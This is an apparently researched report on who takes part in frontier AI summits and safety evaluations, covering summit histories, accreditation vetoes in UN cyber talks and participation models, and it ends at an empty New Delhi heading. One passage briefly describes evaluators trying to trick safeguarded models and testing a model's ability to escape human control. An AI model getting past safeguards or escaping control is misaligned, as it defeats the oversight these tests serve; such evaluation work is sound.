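# Including civil society and social scientists in frontier AI summits and safety evaluations

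## The AI summits and the safety testing of frontier models

Since 2023, governments have met roughly once a year at an international summit on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Ministers, heads of government and company executives use these summits to issue declarations and voluntary commitments. Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and research their risks. Both efforts took shape around a 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park in England. Governments, AI companies and computer scientists have had the central roles in both. Civil society (organisations that are neither part of government nor run for profit, such as rights groups, trade unions and charities) wants a larger role, as do social scientists, who study people and institutions using the methods of fields like sociology, psychology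 and economics.

### Four summits

The United Kingdom hosted the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes it as the first international declaration on the safety of advanced AI.

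The countries at Bletchley also agreed to commission a joint review of the science. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair the group of academics writing it, with advice from a panel drawn from the attending countries. The review was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). An interim version appeared at the second summit and the full version in time for the third. It is now called the International AI Safety Report.

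South Korea followed with a more modest summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit. Each company was to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Governments took on the parallel task of defining their own risk thresholds and agreeing on what should happen when a model reaches one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists this task among the next steps for the summit series.

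Velasco and Martinet's group argues that this sequence shows why regular meetings matter, because a fixed date turned discussion into promises with a deadline. This judgment comes partly from insiders, since Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's four lead authors, had advised the British prime minister on AI, and two contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models. The group was writing in January 2025, before the deadline, so the memo is good evidence that companies made promises but not that they kept them.

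France widened the agenda at its AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit had workstreams on public goods, the labour market, culture and global governance, and a combined one on trust, safety and security. Nine countries launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The priorities in the summit's closing *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI environmentally sustainable. In its one short paragraph on safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments. China and India signed the statement, but the United Kingdom and the United States did not. Several non-governmental bodies also signed it, including the Center for Democracy and Technology and the European consumer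 organisation BEUC.

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 18 and 19 February 2026, according to the Indian government. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives 16 to 21 February as the dates of the wider event. The United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris declaration, were among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at its adoption, according to ThePrint's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact adopted* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91.

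Breadth weakened the declaration's content. Of its seven pillars, which range from access to computing resources to energy efficiency, only "secure and trusted AI" is close to the concerns raised at Bletchley. In a late draft of a few pages, the operative phrases are mostly "we take note" and "we recognize", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times. That draft sets no thresholds or deadlines for companies.

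### How a summit comes together

The AI summits have no treaty or charter. The host government decides the guest list, agenda and format, and most of the organising structure disbands when the summit ends. Eighteen months after the first Oxford memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a sequel by Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series still relied on informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* reaches the same conclusion and adds that outside groups cannot plan for a summit when they learn its host and agenda late.

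Even the choice of host follows custom. The best record of this is *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a file of internal drafts from the Swiss department responsible for communications (UVEK) and the foreign ministry (EDA), which the Swiss government released on request. Officials wrote that no formal process existed for naming hosts, but that an informal "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts had emerged, and that the country holding a summit had a say in where the next one went.

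Switzerland therefore had to win over India. A Swiss minister had signalled interest at Bletchley and again in Paris, and officials had been in touch with their Indian counterparts since December 2024. They co-chaired working groups for the Indian summit and set aside 130,000 Swiss francs for the campaign, including a stand and an event in New Delhi. At the end of 2025 they still had no official answer and knew other countries were interested. President Guy Parmelin could not announce Geneva as the 2027 host until 19 February 2026, at the New Delhi summit. The United Arab Emirates is to follow in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

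The host government usually gives the preparation to a prominent person (Anne Bouverot headed the French summit) and a team of officials. Much of the substance is settled before the summit begins. On 10 February 2026, eight days before the New Delhi summit opened, officials in Brussels circulated the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) to national delegations. It was already a revised draft, complete except for the number of participating countries and the list of endorsers, which read "A", "B" and "C". The version that the Free Press Journal printed after the summit has the same opening and seven pillars. Someone who first saw the text in New Delhi would have had little left to change.

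The Swiss drafts describe a similar plan. About five working groups would each hold online sessions and one meeting in Geneva, and would produce "declarations or agreements" before the summit.

The Bletchley and Paris summits brought in heads of state or government, while the Swiss drafts class Seoul as a ministerial meeting. The series has also had two tracks, a larger one that includes China and a smaller one for allies of the United States. Side events, which are held around a summit but outside the official negotiations, draw far more people than either track. The Swiss budget draft of December 2025 lists a dinner for about 150 ministers and other prominent guests, lunches for about 2,200 people at the two-day core summit, and a week of surrounding events that the organisers hoped would draw more than 10,000.

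This is partly because of money. The same officials put the cost of the British summit at about 43 million francs and planned to spend about 5 million on their own. They could keep spending down by inviting ministers, which avoids the cost of security for heads of state, and by leaving the surrounding programme to others.

### Geneva 2027

The fifth summit will take place at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". BAKOM, the Swiss federal communications office, sets out two priorities for the summit in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*. BAKOM has also announced a series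 of preparatory events called "Road to Geneva", with consultations open to civil society.

The department that includes BAKOM leads the preparations with the foreign and economics ministries. In August 2026 the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its Delegate for the summit. She coordinates the work and is to help shape the summit's direction and bring in high-level participants. AI for Good, a large annual conference of the International Telecommunication Union, will run back-to-back with the summit. So will PAIRS, a symposium on participatory AI research, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

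Admission to the core summit is by invitation, but a sponsorship offer in the released Swiss file included places. A "gold" partner paying at least 250,000 francs would get six, plus a seat on a panel in the official programme, and a partner paying 5,000 francs would get one. The government has since put the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that sponsors' money would not influence the official agenda or the political outcomes. The offer can be consistent with that assurance, since a panel seat gives a sponsor no say in a declaration, but the seat does give the sponsor a hearing that an organisation without funds must obtain some other way.

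The goals of the Geneva summit are still open. In autumn 2026 members of the Swiss parliament tabled motions asking the government to use the summit to work towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models. The motions also ask for an international network that secures independent evaluation of models, because a minimum standard is of little use unless someone can check whether a model meets it. The government is ready to accept these motions, as cash.ch reported in *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, but the lower house has yet to vote. The government opposes a separate motion to start work at Geneva on a binding treaty, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

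### Testing a frontier model

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or what happens when people use it. For example, to measure how far a model could help a criminal break into computer networks, testers give it intrusion tasks, from easy to hard, on isolated machines and record which ones it completes and how often. They may then try to trick the version meant for the public, with its safeguards switched on, into giving the same help. Other evaluations cover topics such as persuasion, bias and a model's ability to escape human control.

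A model that completes a task has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have found the way to draw it out. The British government acknowledged this problem in its 2023 paper introducing the AI Safety Institute, which warns that evaluations may not reveal the full limits of what a system can do.

Developers run the first tests. In 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, that most of the work took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It gave this as one reason for a public institute. Its second reason was that tests bearing on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

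The British body began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the same department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and gets access before release by collaborating with the companies. The United States created a counterpart within its Department of Commerce, which renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. An international network has linked such institutes since 2024. Independent groups such as the American non-profit METR also test models, generally by arrangement with the developer.

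When a model is tested before release, the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or hold the model back. After release, evaluators can learn from usage records and incident reports about effects on people that no laboratory task would reproduce, but by then people are already using the model.

The results go to the developer and, where an institute did the testing, to government; the public sees only what they choose to publish. No evaluator issues a licence. The British institute's founding paper states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe", and is not responsible for release decisions. Those remain with the company. A result carries weight because of promises like those made in Seoul, where companies promised to act once a risk passed a certain threshold. Such a threshold has effect only if somebody has thought to test for that risk and has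 tested for it well.

The summits and the safety tests depend on each other. Governments and companies make commitments at the summits, and the tests show whether a model stays within them. This leaves open who should take part in each.

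## Who counts as civil society, and who chooses the participants

Civil society organisations may have little in common with each other. A host could fulfil a promise to include civil society by inviting a nurses' union, a university ethics centre or a lobby for software exporters, and would get very different help from each. The choice of participants depends on what the host wants them to contribute.

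### Four grounds for a seat

Suppose governments are drafting a commitment on AI systems that assign shifts to warehouse workers. A trade union can tell them what its members want. Those members pay dues, elect the union's leaders and can vote them out, which gives the leaders a mandate to speak for members but not for other workers. Affected people are all those who bear a system's effects, whether or not an organisation speaks for them, so here they include temporary staff who never joined the union.

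A sociologist who has spent a year in such warehouses may know things the union does not, such as how supervisors get round the software or which workers quit instead of complaining. Nobody elected her, and the workers may dislike her findings. She would have a seat because she knows about social effects, and that claim is only as strong as the evidence other researchers can check.

A watchdog compares what a company or ministry promised with what it did, and publishes the difference. It doesn't need members or a theory of work, but it must be independent of those it watches. A union can lack this independence because it bargains with the employer it would be watching and may drop one complaint to win another. A sociologist who needs a company's permission to enter its warehouse can lack it too.

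Citizens chosen by lot have no mandate, and usually no special knowledge or record of investigations. But if several dozen of them hear evidence from all sides and debate it for a few days, their conclusions suggest what the wider public would think if it had time to study the matter. Neither the union leader, whose members expect her to take their side, nor the sociologist, who chose to make a career of the subject, can supply this considered judgment.

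An organisation can qualify on more than one ground, as a large union with good researchers does. A host still has to check each claim separately, because a large membership does not prove that the research is sound.

Elected governments have a better mandate than any charity to speak for workers and citizens within their own borders, and they may object to including civil society on those grounds. But that mandate does not give ministers a sociologist's knowledge or justify letting them audit their own promises.

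### Borderline cases

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the organisations that reviewed its draft, with 30 under "civil society" and 18 under "industry". The civil society list includes RAND, a non-profit American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. It also includes NASSCOM, the association of India's technology industry. NASSCOM fits the usual definition of civil society because it is not run for profit, but its members are companies and it exists to advance their interests, so in practice it is closer to an industry reviewer.

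Most of the other organisations are research institutes, policy think tanks and law centres, whose case for inclusion is their expertise. There are some watchdogs, such as Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that looks for bias in automated decisions, but no trade unions. Five of the 30 also had staff who helped write the report: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Carnegie Endowment and SaferAI. Such overlap is common in a small field, but it makes these five a weaker outside check.

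A list weighted towards researchers is defensible for a summary of research. Social scientists also took part as individuals, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, both senior advisers. But the list is poor evidence that people affected by AI had a say, and the writers used reviewers' comments only "where appropriate".

The four grounds also help with cases that the definition of civil society leaves open. A think tank funded by an AI company is still a non-profit, and its staff still have expertise to offer. But the funding undermines any claim to watch over that company, even if the funder asks for nothing, because staff can guess which findings would put the next grant at risk. A host could reasonably invite the think tank for its expertise, disclose its funding, and choose another organization as a watchdog. Banning all organizations whose funders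 have an interest would go too far, because governments and philanthropists have interests too and few policy institutes would remain.

A social scientist employed by a developer does not belong to civil society. A summit that treats "civil society and social scientists" as a single category could therefore fill it with developers' employees. These researchers may be able to study how millions of people use a model, from records that no outsider can see, but their employers may decide what they can publish.

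An organisation focused on extinction risk and one focused on discrimination may both be independent, but they look for different harms. An expert on how a model might escape human control will not necessarily notice that a hiring tool rejects older women. The organisations also differ in whom they can represent. Older women can form an association that can disown a campaigner who misrepresents them. Extinction would affect everyone, including people not yet born, so no organisation's members could authorise it to speak for all those affected.

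The agenda can determine which of the two has relevant work to do. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to risks from the most advanced capabilities, which include loss of control but not bias. They refer readers to other assessments, including that of a UN scientific panel, for the broader concerns. Algorithm Audit, whose main subject is bias, was therefore reviewing a report that no longer covered it.

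### Invitation and open registration

For invitation-only events such as the core AI summits, the host's officials decide how many places each kind of guest gets, collect names from ministries, embassies and advisers, and send the invitations. They do not have to explain their decisions to anyone they leave out.

Inviting participants works well when officials want expertise, because they can read a researcher's work or ask an academy for names. It also lets them seek out groups that would never have applied, such as a union of domestic workers. But it is a poor way to find watchdogs, because the government is choosing its own critics. Even officials who don't want to exclude critics tend to invite people they already know, and guests who hope to be invited again have a reason to soften their criticism.

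Open registration lets anyone who fills in a form by the deadline attend, up to the capacity of the room, so the host does not choose the participants. The UN used registration for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, invited states and other participants to register by 25 June and particularly encouraged those already travelling to ITU conferences that week.

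The weakness of not selecting participants is that attendance then depends on budgets and visas. A company with a Geneva office can send five people, while a tenants' group in Manila may not be able to send one. The organisers also still have to decide who speaks. When the dialogue's co-chairs asked for volunteers to co-lead its thematic discussions, they received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to a letter published by the United Nations (2026).

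### Accreditation and the UN cyber talks

Accreditation replaces the host's discretion with a procedure. An organisation sends a secretariat details of its purpose and work, the secretariat circulates the application to member states, and the organisation is admitted unless enough of them object. Control over who attends therefore depends on how many objections are needed to exclude an applicant. In the UN's talks on cyber security, a single objection is enough to exclude an organisation.

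States held these talks in two working groups, from 2019 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2025, and have continued them since 2026 in a permanent body called the Global Mechanism. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes* explains that organisations with "consultative status", a standing form of UN recognition, have a clearer route to taking part. A single state's objection can exclude any other organisation. These other organisations include companies and universities as well as civil society groups, so the figures that follow do not cover civil society alone.

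In the first working group, states vetoed all 18 applicants, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Multi-stakeholder governance of cyberspace merely a myth*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, nevertheless counts over 100 non-governmental organisations that contributed to the group as observers. They probably took part through informal meetings or already had consultative status.

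The second group agreed on rules for admission in April 2022, after months of negotiation. According to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*, states then admitted 54 of 86 applicants, alongside 17 organisations with consultative status. They vetoed the other 32, including Microsoft, the think tank Chatham House and FIRST, an association of teams that respond to cyber attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes 27 of the vetoes to Russia.

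Ukraine objected to a few Russian organisations, explaining that they had ties to the Russian government. Russia gave no reasons for its own objections, as Pytlak (2022) reported in *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7*. Applicants learned of their rejection on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Industry Perspective Rejected*, and the session opened on 26 July.

Before the permanent body replaced the working group, Canada and Chile proposed that states settle a disputed application by majority vote if consultations failed, so that a single state could no longer veto it. By July 2025, 41 states supported the proposal, according to Interface's *UN OEWG* (2025), a joint statement by companies, researchers and civil society groups. The signatories also wanted objecting states to give specific reasons, and predicted that consultations alone would change very little. The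 veto stayed because the working group decided by consensus, so any state that wanted to keep it could block its removal.

The new rules, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, made the process more open but did not change who controls it. A state that objects to an organisation must tell the Chair, but it need not say why. The Chair shares what she learns with all member states, whereas under UNODA's earlier rules her predecessor shared it only on request. She may then hold informal consultations for up to three months and report to the next plenary. States can overturn an objection only by consensus, which the objecting state can block. Once accredited, an organisation keeps its accreditation for the rest of a five-year cycle.

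The Global Mechanism took its first applications in April 2026. States blocked 50 of the 92 applicant organisations, and Russia alone objected to 43 (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026, *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*). Both authors work for blocked organisations, but the Dutch delegation gave the same figures at the July plenary.

Other accounts, including one by NAIIS (2026), a Russian information security association approved by states, put the number of applicants at 70. The other 22 probably had consultative status, which would explain why Britain accused Russia of blocking more than half of the applicants while Switzerland said almost half. In its written statement, the EU (2026) said 43 of the 70 were blocked, but its delegate said 50 in the room. The three rounds compare as follows on the narrower count of applicants.

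| Body | Applicants | Blocked | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2019–2021 | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Working group, 2021–2025 | 86 | 32 | 37% |
| Global Mechanism, 2026 | 70 | 50 | 71% |

The consultations went as the joint statement had predicted. The Chair approached all eight objecting states and suggested that they talk to the organisations concerned. She told the July plenary that none had withdrawn an objection, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

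At that plenary, Russia gave a general reason for blocking the organisations, saying that they made unfounded political accusations about who was behind computer attacks or spread propaganda against states. Russia (2022) had made the same argument in the second working group, where it complained about a Harvard study that described it as an organiser of attacks. The rules partly support this argument because they require contributions to be apolitical.

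The argument is hard to accept as a description of the 43, which, as Poland pointed out, included a university centre for international law in Łódź. Estonia replied that criticism of a state is a normal part of debate, and that states may rebut it but should not use accreditation to silence it. If accusing a government of an attack is grounds for exclusion, watchdogs are the most exposed organisations, because their work includes making such accusations with evidence.

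Other states objected too, and Russia complained that they had shut out Russian organisations. EU members vetoed Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, and publicly explained that it belongs to a group that is under EU sanctions and holds a licence from Russia's security service. When states publish their reasons, others can check them, whether or not they agree.

Forty-two organisations got in despite the veto, so Global Partners Digital's *Joint Multistakeholder Statement on the Objections to the Participation of Stakeholders* (2026) overstates the veto's effect when it describes it as now acting as a general bar to non-governmental participation. FIRST and the Moscow State Institute of International Relations both spoke in July 2026, although states had vetoed both in 2022. Other organisations lost access. Britain counted six that had taken part in the earlier working group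 but were now blocked by Russia.

Objections to participants also harm some governments that raised none. Large states can call on their own universities and companies, but Kiribati told the plenary that it has few experts of its own and depends on outside partners of the kind now absent from the meeting. New Zealand made a similar point.

Blocked organisations can still submit written comments and hold events around the meetings. States disagree about whether these organisations can also join the Global Mechanism's thematic groups, which are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026. Canada, Britain and several others say the groups are informal and participants need no accreditation. China, Iran and Cuba want the plenary's rules to apply there too, which would extend each state's veto to the expert discussions.

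### Constituencies in the climate talks

Under the UN climate convention of 1992, governments admit any qualified organisation that applies unless at least a third of the states present object. No single state could keep an organisation out under that rule, and the eight that objected in the cyber talks would have been far too few even if they had all objected to the same organisation.

Admission rules that make it hard to exclude organisations let in thousands of them, far more than could speak. The climate talks therefore have nine constituencies, and an admitted organisation can join one: business, environmental groups, farmers, Indigenous peoples, local governments, researchers, trade unions, women's groups or young people. The members of each constituency choose contacts, called focal points, under their own rules, and some constituencies hold elections. The focal points deal with the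 secretariat, arrange who will speak for the constituency, and share out tickets when a room is too small.

Constituencies shift control from governments to the organisations themselves. They work best for representing affected people, because speakers have to answer to a membership. They also keep different kinds of contribution separate, so a research institute does not take the trade unions' speaking time.

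Elections inside a constituency can still favour organisations that can pay someone to follow the talks all year, and people who belong to no organisation cannot vote in them. Members may also disagree too deeply for one person to speak for them. The environmental constituency, for example, has two rival networks that split its speaking time.

It is also difficult to know how many people support a constituency's statement. In the cyber talks, the United Nations' transcript of the session for accredited organisations records one small foundation speaking for the UN's children and youth constituency, which the foundation said represented over 20,000 youth organisations. The constituency was able to speak through one accredited member, which is useful where states can veto applicants one by one. But the membership figure does not show how many of those organisations had seen the speech.

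### Selection by lot

A lottery can reach people who belong to no organisation. The organisers first decide which population the group should reflect and how many members it needs. They write to a large random sample of addresses and ask those who are willing to serve for their age, sex, education and region. They then draw the final group from these volunteers, again at random but within quotas, so that it resembles the population. If 10,000 letters produced 400 volunteers, the organisers might draw 50 members from them. The members then hear evidence, question experts and deliberate before reaching conclusions.

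The main attraction of the method is that neither a government nor a lobby can pick the members. The organisers still have a good deal of control, because they write the question, choose the experts and prepare the briefing papers. In the example, 96% of the people who received a letter never volunteered. Quotas can correct for the age or education of the people who don't volunteer, but less easily for their lack of trust in public institutions or lack of interest in the subject. Pay, childcare and interpreters persuade some people to take part who otherwise wouldn't.

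Random selection is also harder for an international summit because no address list covers the world. The organisers of the Global Assembly, a group of 100 people who deliberated on climate change in 2021, drew points on a map at random, weighted by population. Local organisations near each point recruited candidates, and a second draw among those candidates selected the members. This gave the local organisations some influence over who could be drawn. With only 100 members, each stood for about 80 million people, and the group was too small to reflect most minorities. Such a group normally disbands when it finishes, so somebody else has to check whether governments act on its conclusions.

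## Attendance and influence at the four AI summits

A summit's host decides who participates, which sessions they may enter, and whether anyone with power will hear them there. Attendance figures do not measure participants' access or influence. Britain planned for about 100 people at Bletchley Park and India counted about 600,000 in New Delhi, but the Indian figure includes exhibition visitors.

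### Four levels of participation

An organisation is present at a summit if its representatives can enter the main event. Attending a side event across town or watching a livestream does not count. An organisation is heard if it can put its views directly to the people who decide the outcome while they can still change it. Speaking on a panel that no minister attends does not count as being heard, and neither does addressing ministers who have already agreed their declaration.

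An organisation shapes the agenda if the governments consider a subject or a passage of text because the organisation proposed it. It shares in the decision if the outcome needs its consent, for instance because it has a vote or sits in a drafting group that works by consensus. An organisation need not reach these levels in order, since campaigners can sometimes get a subject onto the agenda without attending.

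The best-known ranking of this kind comes from the American anti-poverty and urban renewal programmes of the 1960s. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969), who had advised the US housing department on the subject, ranked the ways officials involved poor residents on eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only pretend to involve residents. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because residents may listen, speak and even sit on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents' power ranges from bargaining with officials to running the programme.

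One of her cases shows that a hearing can give people little influence. In Providence, Rhode Island, officials proposed four playgrounds for the white part of a neighbourhood and two for the black part, although half the residents were black. When black representatives objected, an official replied with a long technical account of land costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, and they endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see that the budget allowed a fairer plan.

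The top rungs of Arnstein's ladder fit a summit badly, because a declaration is a promise by governments. Residents could in principle run a neighbourhood clinic, but no campaign group expects to manage a declaration. Arnstein also equated participation with power, so she thought consultation on its own was a sham, which is too harsh for some participants. A sociologist needs ministers to take account of her evidence but has no obvious claim to a vote, and a watchdog that helped to write a commitment would later have to audit its own work.

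Her division between powerless residents and powerful officials is also too simple here, and she admitted that neither group was a single bloc. Civil society at an AI summit can include both a union confederation with 191 million members and an institute with a dozen researchers. Finally, outsiders can rarely establish whether officials meant to manipulate anyone, but they can more easily find out who attended and when the governments agreed on the text.

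Judged by the four levels, civil society and academic organisations had the following standing at each summit.

| Summit | Present | Heard | Shaped the agenda | Shared in the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 46 organisations, by invitation | By British ministers beforehand; by leaders only after the main agreements | Possibly, through earlier events | No |
| Seoul, 2024 | 9 organisations, by invitation | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | No |
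| Paris, 2025 | A few organisations among more than 1,000 guests | Little, since governments met apart | In part, through preparatory groups | Not on the declaration |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Anyone who registered, except on the leaders' day | By some officials | In part, through preparatory groups | No |

### Bletchley

The British government kept its summit small on purpose. Its guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), says that only a "small and focused discussion" among around 100 participants could meet the summit's objectives, which concerned misuse of the most capable models and loss of control over them. Officials acknowledged that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and replace jobs, but they thought other international bodies and national governments were better placed to address those risks.

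Matt Clifford, one of the organisers, said that Bletchley Park was a small venue, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He defended inviting the leading AI companies, arguing that firms building potentially dangerous systems should face scrutiny.

About 150 people attended. The UK government listed 46 organisations under "academia and civil society", slightly more than the 40 in its industry group. But 17 of the 46 were universities or parts of universities, and a few were not civil society groups in the usual sense. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency is a British public body, and Cohere for AI was the research arm of a company that was also on the industry list. The government invited persistent critics of the AI companies, such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, but no trade unions.

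On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Three British groups coordinated it: the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. Cantwell-Corn published the main passages in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The signatories wrote that "the communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit".

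The signatories called the government's involvement of civil society "selective and limited", though two of them, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, had been invited. They also objected to the summit being held behind closed doors and to its attention to remote existential risks when people were already losing jobs and loans because of algorithms. They wanted the communities most exposed to such harms to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". Taken literally, an equal seat would give these communities a share in the decision, which no AI summit has done.

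Sunak had defended the focus on extreme risks a few days earlier. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded 'missed opportunity'* reported him saying that people need not lose sleep over them now, but that the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. A government can reasonably hold a meeting on one kind of risk, which answers the complaint about the subject but not the one about who attended, since unions and rights groups might also have had something to say about extreme risks.

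In reply to concerns about attendance, the government said it had listened to others beforehand. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted a roundtable for civil society groups, and ministers attended most of the 24 events before the summit. Some participants at these events asked officials to draw on social scientists when dealing with bias. The four official partners were the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, an industry association. Hare objected in *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that such events could not replace the knowledge of unions, children's rights organisations and civil liberties groups.

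At the summit itself, the timing left guests little chance to change anything. The first day consisted mainly of roundtables, including one on elections, bias and inequality. Countries agreed the Bletchley Declaration that same day, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened a smaller group of governments, companies and experts. Amba Kak, the head of the AI Now Institute, described herself as "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room" and warned the group that a handful of companies were gaining too much power. The AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023) shows that when she spoke, Sunak had just announced the companies' agreement to have their models tested before release.

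Other guests shared her view of the guest list. Twelve organisations and individuals who attended signed the CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They called themselves "a limited few" who could not speak for the diverse communities that AI affects, and asked future hosts to invite more people from outside Europe and North America.

### Seoul

The second summit was smaller, and the leaders met online. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists nine participants from academia and civil society and 18 from industry. Only two of the nine were Korean, both universities. The categories are loose. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute was listed under academia and civil society at Bletchley and under industry in Seoul.

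The day before the summit opened, six Korean organisations, including a committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, protested in Minbyun's *Statement of Korean Civil Society on the 2024 AI Seoul Summit* (2024) that the government had not invited groups critical of its AI policies. They also complained that the official website did not properly disclose how the summit would work or who would take part. Inclusion was one of the summit's three themes, and the minister responsible had explained it as sharing the benefits of AI and respecting different languages and cultures. The organisations replied that poorer countries and marginalised people should help to govern AI and not merely receive its benefits.

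President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired the leaders' session, where selected companies presented their safety measures, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Ministers met in person the next day, while a separate AI Global Forum took place at the same site. CSIS mentions no civil society speaker at the leaders' session.

The companies, by contrast, shared in the main decision, because the Seoul commitments were their own promises and no government could adopt them without their agreement. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that attended both summits, thought this gave companies all the leverage, because they can walk away from a voluntary system. He told Computer Weekly, for its *AI Seoul Summit review*, that the lack of union and civil society representation at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied".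 Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, who had helped organise the open letter, was more positive about the subject matter, because participants now discussed harms already happening.

In the Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the European Union promised to include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI.

### Paris

France promised to involve outsiders more in its summit. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research institute, reports that France's digital ambassador, Henri Verdier, announced that outsiders could join the preparations in five tracks but did not explain how. The organisers later held an online consultation and set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, academics and rights groups, judges that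 the working groups had "variable impact". Still, no earlier AI summit had involved outsiders in its preparations to a comparable extent.

The summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and about 100 side events took place around it. The main event was harder to get into. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that attended, regretted in its statement *AI Action Summit* that the hosts invited only a few civil society groups, and especially few from outside Europe and North America.

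Attending the AI Action Summit did not guarantee contact with governments. Konstantinos Komaitis wrote in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that governments had no direct contact with other participants on the first day, met behind closed doors on the second, and alone supplied the content of the final statement. Laura Caroli similarly described, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, companies and investors looking for business while everyone else seemed to be at "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit".

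Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used copyright licences, had a better experience. It received an invitation and a place on a panel about international governance, and it welcomed the variety of civil society speakers. But it concedes in *The AI Action Summit & Civil Society's (Possible) Impact* that such groups "may not hold the pen" or sit in the negotiating room.

The non-governmental bodies that signed the Paris statement showed their support for it, but signing did not give them a share in the decision, because the governments could have adopted the text without their signatures.

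### New Delhi

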